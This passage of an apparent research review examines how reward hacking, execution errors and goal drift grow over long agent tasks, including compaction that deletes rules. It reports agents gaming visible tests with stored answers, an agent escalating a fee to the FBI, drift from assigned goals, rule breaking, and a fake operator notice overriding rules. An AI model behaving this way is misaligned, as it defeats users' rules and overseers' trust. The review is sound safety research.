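This is weak evidence that the horizon hardly matters, because the experiment barely tested long horizons. Since γ was drawn uniformly, 90% of the agents had an effective horizon of less than 10 steps, and only 1% had one of more than 100. The environments probably also made foresight less useful than it is in most real tasks. The researchers chose the effects of actions at random, so an agent would have found it hard to set up anything that lasted, whereas in Camera Dropbox a parked box stays where it is.

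Neither experiment compares how much true reward agents lose when trained on the same flawed reward in runs of, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 steps. That would be the obvious way to measure how the loss grows with run length, but published examples seem to be very rare. Researchers often build a flaw into an environment to test a remedy, as in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026). *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), also does not include the number of steps among the main causes of reward hacking it proposes, which are the loss of detail when people reduce their goals to a score, the strength of the optimisation, and the way models and their evaluators adapt to each other.

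### Longer programs, larger gaps

The closest recent evidence from language model agents concerns task size. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build 30 programs, from a simple file reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents received a written specification and visible tests, each covering one feature. The researchers then ran hidden tests that used several features together, as the specification required. They treat the visible pass rate as the proxy and the hidden pass rate as the true reward.

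The agents passed nearly all the visible tests regardless of program size, but the gap between visible and hidden test results grew as programs got larger. For every tenfold increase in program size, the 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points. The largest gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000.

A rising percentage means total harm grows faster than the task. If the share of a program that fails in real use went from 10% to 37% as the program became ten times longer, the amount of failing code would grow 37-fold. But the data come from different programs, and the larger ones may simply be harder. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap, and lines of code don't measure how many steps an agent takes.

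Most of the gap also seems to come from a lack of skill. On a database task, for example, agents wrote a separate piece of code for each type of query. Each piece passed its own test, but the code failed when a query combined several types. Zhao and colleagues call this reward hacking, but they found that deliberate exploits were rare. The agents had the correct goal in writing, so many of these failures are closer to execution errors than to the pursuit of a wrong goal. That would explain why stronger models had smaller gaps here, while larger networks often did worse in Pan and colleagues' experiments.

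When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9. But the gap rose by 25 points on a task to build a compiler, which translates programs into instructions a machine can run.

The researchers also tracked the gap as agents kept revising their programs. More revision did not reliably close it, and in several settings the gap widened later in the search. For example, in one attempt at the compiler, the agent wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The same search also produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure chose the table because it ranked programs by their visible score.

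## Experiments on language model agents: errors per step and length of task

Most experiments on long tasks give a language model agent a correct goal and measure how often it succeeds as the task gets longer. The failures they record are therefore mainly execution errors, although people often cite them as evidence that goal errors compound.

### From error rate to task length

If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task, an agent that gets each step right with probability p completes T steps with probability

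p^T

The longest task the agent completes with probability s has

T = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. An agent that is 99% accurate per step can finish 69 steps half the time, and one that is 99.9% accurate can finish 693. Anyone who tested only single steps would see a gain of less than one percentage point, although the agent can now do tasks ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, whose title refers to the small gains on single steps.

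The formula also assumes that every step is equally risky and that errors are never repaired. Agents violate all of these assumptions to some degree, and the results depend on which one fails.

### Measuring length in human time

Counting steps is awkward because agents divide the same work differently, so METR uses human working time instead. METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An agent then makes six separate attempts at each task. Reviewers look for runs that earned their score by reward hacking and correct the scores where necessary. Finally, METR fits a curve of this form:

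P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. The horizon is a poor measure of how many steps the agent takes, since agents usually need fewer actions than people do.

Recent estimates of time horizons are long and uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May 2026, METR was warning that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them.

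METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), relying on reporting by The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The task horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The new suite includes much longer tasks, but the time a person would need is only an estimate for most of them.

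The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contained a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people. In March, METR (2026) made a rough correction for noisy task lengths that would lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

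Horizons are much shorter for ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor Ramez Naam (2026) compares METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal tasks. Naam finds that extrapolating from METR's data gives 80% horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Faisal puts the internal figures at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google.

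Part of this gap may come from goals that are hard to specify. METR found that agents do worse when tasks are messier than its standard ones and when people judge the work as a whole. Faisal reports that in one of the new tasks, models had to design an AI evaluation that METR could use in its research, and METR's staff judged none of the designs good enough. An agent can fail such a task because it lacks skill or because it misjudges what the staff want, and the score doesn't separate the two.

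### A half-life for agents

The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that the p^T formula, applied to minutes of human time instead of steps, fits METR's early data fairly well. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. If it is constant, then

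P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

and the 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing Monday's and Tuesday's.

The formula also gives every other horizon as a fraction of the 50% horizon, h. The 80% horizon is h × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32h, the 90% horizon is about 0.15h, and the 99% horizon is about 0.0145h. An agent with a half-life of 40 hours could do 13-hour tasks with 80% reliability, but only 35-minute tasks with 99%. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon will reach any given length about 22 months after the 50% horizon does.

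Ord's evidence was suggestive at best. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first data set, had a horizon of 59 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%. The ratio between them is 0.25, while the theory predicts 0.32. Ord judged that the exponential curve, which has one parameter fewer, fitted about as well as METR's, but he left a formal comparison to others.

People already seemed to be an exception to the constant-hazard pattern. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would then predict success on about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. (Ord's essay gives the prediction as 6.25%, an arithmetic error that understates the difference.) People may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, or the data may combine testers of different ability.

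### Failure rates that fall with length

Hamilton (2026) made the formal comparison by letting the hazard rate change with length. The Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how machines wear out and how long patients survive, adds a shape parameter κ:

P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

With κ = 1, this is Ord's model. The hazard rises over time if κ is above 1 and falls if κ is below 1. When it falls, an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the next. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model tested, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and about 0.37 for people.

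The table gives the success rates these values imply for agents, or people, with the same 50% horizon.

| Length of task | Constant hazard (κ = 1) | κ = 0.6 | Human value (κ = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of h | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Half of h | 71% | 63% | 58% |
| h | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice h | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times h | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

For a given half-life, a falling hazard makes an agent more likely to complete very long tasks but less likely to complete short ones. For the agent with a 40-hour half-life, κ = 0.6 cuts the 99% horizon from 35 minutes to about two.

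Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), giving up the constant hazard rate because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. But the Weibull curve doesn't clearly fit better than METR's. Hamilton found that each curve fitted better than the other for seven language models, and an overall comparison slightly favoured METR's. The two curves nearly coincide between 20% and 80% success and diverge widely outside that range. Ord calculates that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's, and the data aren't enough to tell which is right. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because estimating one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

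More capable models had lower hazard rates overall, but Hamilton found no relation between a model's size and κ. If that holds, progress has come from making errors rarer at every task length, without much changing how failure depends on length. Hamilton warns that the estimates for weaker models are poor because those models fail almost immediately.

### Does the agent become more reliable as it works?

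The data don't directly show whether the hazard falls because agents settle into a task and correct their mistakes. METR records whether a run succeeded and how long the task takes a person, so both Ord and Hamilton infer what happens during a task by comparing different tasks. Hamilton points out that longer tasks are usually harder too.

Mixing easy and hard tasks can produce a falling hazard even if no agent improves during a run. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half 10 hours. At first, failures occur at the average of the two rates, which corresponds to a half-life of 1.8 hours. Among tasks of 10 hours or more, the agent succeeds almost only on the easier kind, so the measured rate corresponds to a half-life of about 10 hours. Ord described this effect in the original essay.

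METR's repeated runs of the same tasks suggest that an agent's success depends heavily on which task it is given, even among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If every task had carried the same chance of failure per minute, six attempts at one task would all have ended the same way only 3% to 7% of the time. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance of finishing each task of that length.

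Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, did not assume a fixed relationship between human time and difficulty. Fithian instead used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose steadily with each doubling of human time. The small rise between 2 and 30 minutes is hard to reconcile with a constant hazard, under which an agent that succeeds on 90% of two-minute tasks would succeed on only 21% of thirty-minute ones. It also means that raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

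### Lengthening the same task

A cleaner experiment takes one task and makes it longer. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) does this with a benchmark called HORIZON, using more than 3,100 runs by agents based on GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models. The tasks involved websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. The paper defines a task's length as the smallest number of useful actions an ideal agent would need. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has a length of eight, even if an agent takes fifty actions to do it.

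They lengthened the operating-system and database tasks by inserting steps that the agent couldn't skip, such as an extra permission check. They lengthened the web and robot tasks by joining several independent tasks into one, so the agent also had to keep track of them all and check that one hadn't undone another.

Success fell as tasks got longer, but the length at which it collapsed depended on the domain. A robot agent might reliably move one coloured cube but fail completely at a task with three sequential steps. Web agents could cope with similar numbers of steps, so no single per-step error rate describes both kinds of agent.

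The mix of failures also changed as tasks got longer, with planning and memory faults coming to dominate. In one planning failure, an agent migrating a database deleted the backup before it had finished transferring the data. One of the memory faults, losing sight of a constraint, overlaps with goal drift. The researchers used a language model to label failed runs with seven kinds of fault, after comparing its labels with those of human experts on 40 runs. Agreement was good, with a kappa score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

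This is hard to reconcile with a fixed chance of error at every step, which would produce more failures on longer tasks but leave the mix of failures much the same. However, the researchers lengthened tasks by adding subgoals and branches, so the longer tasks also required more complicated plans, and the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of length.

*Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers by Chen and colleagues, reports that the same model can complete longer tasks when it has better software for managing its memory, tools and retries. An error rate per step therefore describes the model and its software together, and can change even if the model doesn't. The survey leaves open whether any general theory can predict reliability over long tasks. Few researchers seem to have tried to build one, since only 10 of the 1,419 papers in the survey's first search dealt mainly with why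 long tasks go wrong or how to oversee long-running agents.

### Agents that read their own mistakes

Language model agents compound errors in a way that p^T does not account for. An agent usually chooses its next action after reading a record of what it has done, including its mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues isolated this effect with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn the model received some of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, even for models that were almost perfect on a single turn.

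Long inputs are harder for models to use, which could have explained the fall. To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, the researchers rewrote the history to contain a chosen proportion of wrong answers, then tested the model at the same later turn. The more errors the history contained, the more likely the model was to make another. A plausible reason is that these models learn to continue text in keeping with what came before, including any mistakes.

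Making the models larger didn't remove the effect. Models trained to reason before answering were largely free of it and could carry out far more steps in one turn. So this kind of compounding probably depends on how developers train and run a model. Where it occurs, p falls during a run, and expected errors grow faster than linearly with the number of steps until the agent is nearly always wrong.

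The same mechanism could also affect an agent with a wrong goal, because an agent that has cut one corner will read that it did so. However, Sinha and colleagues tested arithmetic slips, not wrong goals.

Errors can also derail an agent in open-ended work, where no single mistake has to be fatal. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs had agents run a simulated vending machine business. The agents had to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee, all easy tasks, in runs that could exceed 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some, often after misreading a delivery date or forgetting an order, and the agents rarely recovered. One agent wrongly concluded that its business had failed, tried to close it, and reported the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

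The collapses showed no clear relation to when the model reached its input limit, so running out of memory doesn't seem to explain them. Andon Labs has since released Vending-Bench 2, which simulates a full year and scores models by the money left in the bank. When it launched in November 2025, the best model turned $500 into about $5,500 on average. Newer models are much better at staying in business, but an average can still hide a collapse, so the spread between runs matters as much as the mean.

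Unlike pass rates, scores in money show how much an error costs. A late delivery loses a few sales, but an agent that wrongly believes the business has closed loses the income from every remaining day. The second kind of error does more harm the earlier it happens and the longer the run continues, even if the agent makes no other errors.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If an agent fails a long task ten times, it may have made the same mistake each time or ten different ones. A wrong goal should produce the first pattern. Hägele and colleagues, who split error into bias and variance, call the share due to variance incoherence:

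incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

A value of 0 means every attempt goes wrong in the same way, and a value of 1 means the errors have no common direction.

The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025. The tests included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, SWE-bench programming problems, and questions about safety. In all of these tests, incoherence rose with longer reasoning and more actions.

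Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger models made more coherent errors on easy questions, but on hard ones they were no more coherent, and sometimes less so. The researchers also trained small models of various sizes to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

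Hägele and colleagues conclude from this that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of an unintended goal, which goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as an agent becomes more consistent. If bias² falls from 4 to 1 and variance from 4 to 3, incoherence rises from 50% to 75%, although the agent is now both more consistent and more accurate. Incoherence also doesn't measure how severe the remaining errors are.

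Models also tend to think longest about the problems they find hardest, so difficulty could explain the link between long reasoning and incoherent errors. The researchers partly dealt with this by comparing attempts at the same problem. Errors became much more incoherent when a model happened to reason for longer than its median, but slightly more coherent when the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget. Long reasoning may therefore happen because an attempt has already gone wrong, in which case making an agent think for longer wouldn't make its errors more random.

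Measured incoherence also depends on how attempts are scored. If the only score is pass or fail and an agent fails a fraction q of its attempts, its bias² is q², its variance is q(1 − q), and its incoherence is 1 − q. An agent that makes random slips on 1% of steps would have an incoherence of 90% on a 10-step task and 37% on a 100-step task. On very long tasks it would appear perfectly consistent because it would fail every time, even though the reason would differ each time. This effect runs opposite to the trend that Hägele and colleagues found, so it can't explain their result. But GPT-5's failures on the tasks it always failed may have had different causes, so a pass rate of zero doesn't prove that an agent had the wrong goal.

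Because the method needs a known target, Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet learn much from it about open-ended or hidden goals. But they sensibly conclude that if capable models are unlikely to pursue an accidental goal coherently, the goals that developers train into them by mistake deserve relatively more attention.

### Which errors add up

Whether systematic errors matter more than random ones over a long run depends on how the errors combine. In a task that a single error ruins, a random error does as much damage as a systematic one. In continuing work, where each step adds a little profit or loss, systematic errors accumulate while random ones partly cancel.

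Suppose each step has an average error of b in the same direction, plus a random error with variance s² that is independent of the others. After T steps, the expected square of the total error is

b²T² + s²T

If random error makes up 99% of the squared error at a single step, then s² = 99b², and systematic error makes up T/(T + 99) of the total after T steps. That share is 1% after one step, 50% after 99 steps and 99% after about 10,000. An agent can therefore move steadily in the wrong direction over a long task even if its error at each step is almost entirely random.

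This seems to contradict the finding that longer runs are more incoherent. The calculation assumes that errors add up and that the size of b stays fixed, whereas Hägele and colleagues mostly scored final answers and completed programs. An early error in such a task can change the rest of the attempt, so results vary more between attempts when the task is longer. Their result is a poor guide to agents whose small losses accumulate, such as those that set prices or handle customer tickets.

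Errors that vary between attempts also don't necessarily cancel out within a single attempt. Suppose a company runs a hundred support agents, and each misreads the refund policy in its own way. Some are too generous and others too strict, so a comparison of the hundred shows mostly variance. But each agent applies its own misreading to every ticket it handles until someone corrects it. The company's total refunds may come out about right, while the number of customers who get the wrong refund grows in proportion to the number of tickets.

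## Experiments on language model agents: goals and rules that weaken during a run

Researchers study goal drift by stating a goal clearly at the start of a run and measuring whether the agent still follows it later. This differs from an error such as misreading a refund policy, where the agent is wrong from the start.

### A fund manager under pressure

Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024 in a simulated stock market. Each model acted as an agent managing a portfolio at a fictional investment firm. Each step was one quarter, in which the agent saw new prices and used tools to buy and sell stocks. The researchers instructed it either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held. They chose the stocks so that money spent on one goal couldn't serve the other.

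In the adversarial pressure condition, the agent managed the fund for 30 quarters while receiving emails and news articles that favored the competing goal. For example, a pension fund might complain about poor returns, but no message included an instruction to change the agent's goal. Messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty. Once an agent began to drift, it also received articles praising the new direction.

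In the goal-switching condition, the researchers instructed the agent to pursue profit first and return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. They varied the length of the profit phase, up to 64 quarters, and scored the 10 quarters after it. They also ran a version with added pressure during those 10 quarters.

They scored drift in two ways, each time comparing the test run with a baseline run that had no pressure and no earlier phase:

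- **Drift by action** is the share of the budget spent on the assigned goal in the baseline run, minus the same share in the test run.
- **Drift by inaction** is the share of the portfolio still in the wrong stocks at the end of the test run, minus the same share in the baseline run. It applies only after a goal switch, when the agent has old stocks to sell.

An agent that spends 80% of its budget on the assigned goal in the baseline run and 60% under pressure scores 0.2 for drift by action. Negative scores count as zero.

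With plain instructions, agents under pressure had action scores of 0.51 to 0.93 when their assigned goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 when it was cutting emissions. The more capable models drifted more on the profit goal, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9 and the smaller models from the same families scored between 0.5 and 0.6. Drift fell sharply for every model when the instructions also described the assigned goal as the agent's "one and only goal".

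Even with these stronger instructions, three of the four models drifted substantially after a goal switch, and they drifted more after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters without any pressure. The exception, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never drifted by action in 240 runs, some longer than 100,000 tokens, although it left a few old holdings unsold in the hardest condition. Drift by inaction was generally larger than drift by action. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought the right stocks almost every time but left more of the old ones unsold as the profit phase grew longer.

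The action score averages over all the quarters so far, which can make a sudden change look gradual. Suppose an agent with equal budgets each quarter follows its goal perfectly for 10 quarters and then abandons it completely. Its score is 0 after 10 quarters, 0.5 after 20 and 0.67 after 30, although its behaviour changed only once.

### Inheriting another agent's drift

Menon and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift*. They scored each quarter separately, so an agent's drift score could fall back to zero if it returned to its goal. Over 30 quarters of pressure to abandon the goal of profit, GPT-4o mini drifted, but every newer model stayed at or near zero.

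The researchers then let GPT-4o mini run the fund for 30 quarters. They had a newer model take over for the next 10, presenting GPT-4o mini's record as the newer model's own history. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

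A longer inherited history made recovery harder. When models inherited a record from GPT-4o mini with a 16-quarter first phase and a missed goal switch, GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash returned to zero. When that phase lasted 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 did so consistently. Most of the others spent new money correctly but kept the old stocks. A longer phase also gives an agent more examples of the wrong behaviour to copy, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

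Some of what looked like drift may have been a specification error caused by unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini struggled to recover until the researchers stated explicitly that the whole budget included stocks the fund already held.

Whether an agent inherits drift also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, agents had to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages urged them to treat the sickest first. All the newer models except Qwen3-235B recovered well after taking over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had faced this pressure. Drift in this test would have made the queue fairer, so a drift score measures disobedience and may have little to do with harm.

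### Pressure and the model's own values

Pressure can come from the material an agent works on. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave three coding agents a rule and then 12 programming requests in random order. In half the experiments, the code included comments against the rule. Under one rule, for example, the agent had to save time by using a stored login instead of rechecking the user's credentials before a sensitive operation.

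When comments warned that this was insecure, GPT-5 mini deliberately broke the rule in none of the runs at the first request but in all of them by the ninth, according to a second model that judged its intentions. It drifted very little when the rule required the check and the comments argued for speed. Across the experiments, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 broke their rules mainly when the comments appealed to security or privacy. Comments about data quality, however, led Grok Code Fast 1 to stop protecting personal data.

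Without the comments arguing against their rules, the agents broke those rules much less often. Even then, GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 increasingly ignored an instruction to write passwords into the code. The judge didn't consider these violations deliberate, so they may be execution errors. In the experiments with comments, every new request also exposed the agent to new arguments, so the rise in violations over 12 requests could be due to more steps, more persuasion or both.

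### Steps, tokens and content

Arike and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the context's length from the effect of its content. They replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower than in the original experiment for nearly every model, so distance from the instructions couldn't explain most of the original drift. Next they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies and tool calls with random text, and drift rose as this text accumulated.

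They concluded that agents copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, much as models make more arithmetic mistakes after reading their own earlier ones. The evidence is only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. Also, an agent that imitates random text can't place trades, so its high score may reflect broken tool use rather than a change of goal. Menon and colleagues' transfer experiment supports the same explanation more directly, because models that had resisted 30 quarters of pressure drifted when the history contained another agent's drift.

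*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested twelve models that read eight formatting rules and then investigated a simulated fault in a web application. Gamage checked their compliance at six points between turns 5 and 25. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of runs at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but it included a required incident number every time.

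Not all of the results for individual rules fit Gamage's conclusion that models gradually stop following prohibitions but keep following requirements. Mistral Large 3 obeyed bans on headings, the first person and the word "however" at least 87% of the time. Qwen 3.5 left out a required closing tag in more than half of its runs. Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules at any length. The results therefore support the narrower claim that some models gradually return to habits, such as using bullet points, that a rule had suppressed.

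Failures rose with the amount of text in the conversation. Taking the number of turns into account as well barely improved predictions of failure. The kind of text mattered too. Gamage gave two models either descriptions of cloud-computing tools or neutral descriptions of at least the same length. The neutral text accounted for about 38% of the extra failures in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of those in Llama 3.3 70B.

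Drift may also level off. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured how far a model's word probabilities differed from GPT-4.1's, given the same goal and conversation. They fitted the change from one turn to the next with

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ

where Dₜ is the difference at turn t. If a is positive and b is between −1 and 0, the difference settles at −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, this level was 20.4. Harm that followed such a curve would eventually grow only in proportion to the length of the run.

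However, the conversations lasted only about ten turns, far too few to show what happens over hundreds. Random variation alone tends to make b negative, because readings usually fall after a very high one. A model can also differ from GPT-4.1 without departing from its goal.

### How compaction deletes a rule

So far the agent could still see its instructions. In a longer run, the software may delete them. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, describes how this happens:

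1. A user or a company document gives the agent a rule, such as never sending email outside the company.
2. Someone asks the agent to send a draft contract to an outside lawyer. The agent refuses and sends it to a colleague instead.
3. The agent keeps working, and files and tool results fill its history until it reaches a limit.
4. The software replaces the older part with a summary written by a language model. The summary keeps what the agent needs for its current task, but the rule hasn't mattered recently and may drop out.
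5. Someone asks the agent to email the lawyer again, and this time it does.

Chen measured the effect with nine tasks, each with a rule and a later request that an agent would naturally fulfil by breaking the rule. A program checked whether the agent's final action broke the rule. Seven models tried each task three times in every condition.

| What the agent had | Average violation rate | Range across models |
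|---|---|---|
| No rule at any point | 47% | 33–63% |
| The rule in its full history | 0% | 0% |
| A summary of the history that had contained the rule | 30% | 0–59% |
| The same kind of summary, with the rule added back | 0% | 0% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5 broke rules most often after compaction, in 59% of runs. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 4%, and GLM-5.1 never did. In a set of 405 compacted runs, including some where Chen had planted text to help push the rule out of the summary, agents broke the rule in 38% of runs where the summary had dropped it and in none where the summary had kept it.

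A further test supports the view that omitting the rule from the summary causes violations. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when Chen gave it a summary without the rule, and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. It also obeyed the rule throughout an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens, but that is short for a modern agent, so the test doesn't show whether the model would still obey the rule in a much longer history.

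The model that writes the summary can matter more than the model that acts on it. Three agents broke the rules 7% to 13% of the time when they worked from GLM-5.1's summaries. GLM-5.1 itself broke them 53% of the time when it worked from DeepSeek's summaries.

Compaction raised violations of ordinary company rules, such as a spending limit, by 50 percentage points, but raised violations of safety norms, such as not disclosing personal data, by only 6. Models often follow the safety norms without being told, whereas a spending limit exists only in the agent's instructions. Compaction had no effect on rules in the system message, which the software preserved, but it greatly increased violations of rules in user messages, stored memories and tool results.

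Chen deliberately used very short summaries, so the 30% figure is not an estimate for typical deployments. When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%.

### Repeated compaction

Violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction. Once a summary omits a rule, later summaries usually omit it too, because each one builds on the last. Suppose an agent compacts its history every 100 steps, each compaction has a one in three chance of deleting a rule, and the agent loses 1 point for every step it takes without the rule.

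| Steps | Compactions before the last 100 steps | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 1 | 33 |
| 500 | 4 | 240 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 705 |
| 2,000 | 19 | 1,700 |

Lengthening the run fivefold, from 200 steps to 1,000, makes the loss about 21 times larger. Doubling it to 2,000 steps multiplies the loss by only 2.4, because the agent has almost certainly lost the rule by then. Harm first accelerates and then grows roughly in proportion to length, as it does for a copy that gradually goes off course. Here, though, compactions cause the acceleration, so an agent whose input limit let it work for 1,000 steps before compacting would lose nothing in that time.

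Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, looked for the same loss in more capable agents working for hours. In one test, agents had to rebuild a program from scratch. The first message prohibited copying the original, using the internet, and basing the work on the original code. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth 1.93, and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the software explicitly prompted the model to keep constraints.

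Part of this rise may come from differences between models. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. If the models that leave out the most rules also compact most often, they will dominate the later averages.

Losing a rule also didn't explain why agents broke it. In these runs, agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, when all three rules were still in their context. The researchers suggest that cheating may even cause the loss, because an agent that is already cheating has little reason to include the rule in its summary.

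Task scores were a poor indicator of the missing rules. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same however often the software compacted their history, because they could reread their work in saved files. GPT-5.3-Codex scored worse with frequent compaction on one of the three benchmarks, but not on the test in which it was losing its rules.

Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in 44 real coding sessions. Summaries dropped 19% of users' instructions overall. They dropped 6% of instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) reports heavier losses in records of coding agents, where no method kept more than 28.6% of users' side constraints. The figures differ partly because Salle and colleagues also counted the main requirements, which the summaries dropped least often. They didn't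 measure whether the missing instructions affected the finished work.

### Keeping the rule in view

Chen's method, constraint pinning, protects rules that the software can delete during compaction. It stores them separately and adds them back word for word after every compaction. This reduced violations to zero for all seven models and added only about 47 tokens. It also didn't make agents overcautious. They completed 99% of permitted requests with the pinned rule, compared with 90% when the rule appeared only in the full history.

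Pinning is weaker against deception. Violations rose to 17% when the agent received a fake operator notice that new policies had replaced the pinned ones. Adding a warning that nothing in the conversation could override the pinned rules reduced violations only to 10%. An agent that learns of policy changes through the same text as everything else can't reliably tell a real change from a fake one. Pinning also can't protect an expectation that nobody wrote down.

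*Lost in Context Compaction* reports that a small model can maintain such a list automatically by reading each user message for constraints. Users can help by repeating an instruction, placing it late in the conversation and phrasing it as a strict order.

Reminders also reduce drift when nothing has been deleted. Dongre and colleagues restated the goal at turns 4 and 7 of conversations with customers simulated by language models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated level at which drift settled fell from 20.4 to 17.6. In some cases drift resumed after the reminder, so a long run would probably need regular reminders.

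Another approach is to store the agent's plan in ordinary software that makes the agent follow it. Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, removed such a store from an agent playing a puzzle game, and the rate at which the agent abandoned the plan rose from 0 to 1. This result is less striking than it looks, because the software still worked out a plan for scoring but no longer showed it to the agent, which could hardly follow a plan it never saw. The rate of 1 also comes from only two runs, and no agent in the project completed a level.

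### A trained supervisor

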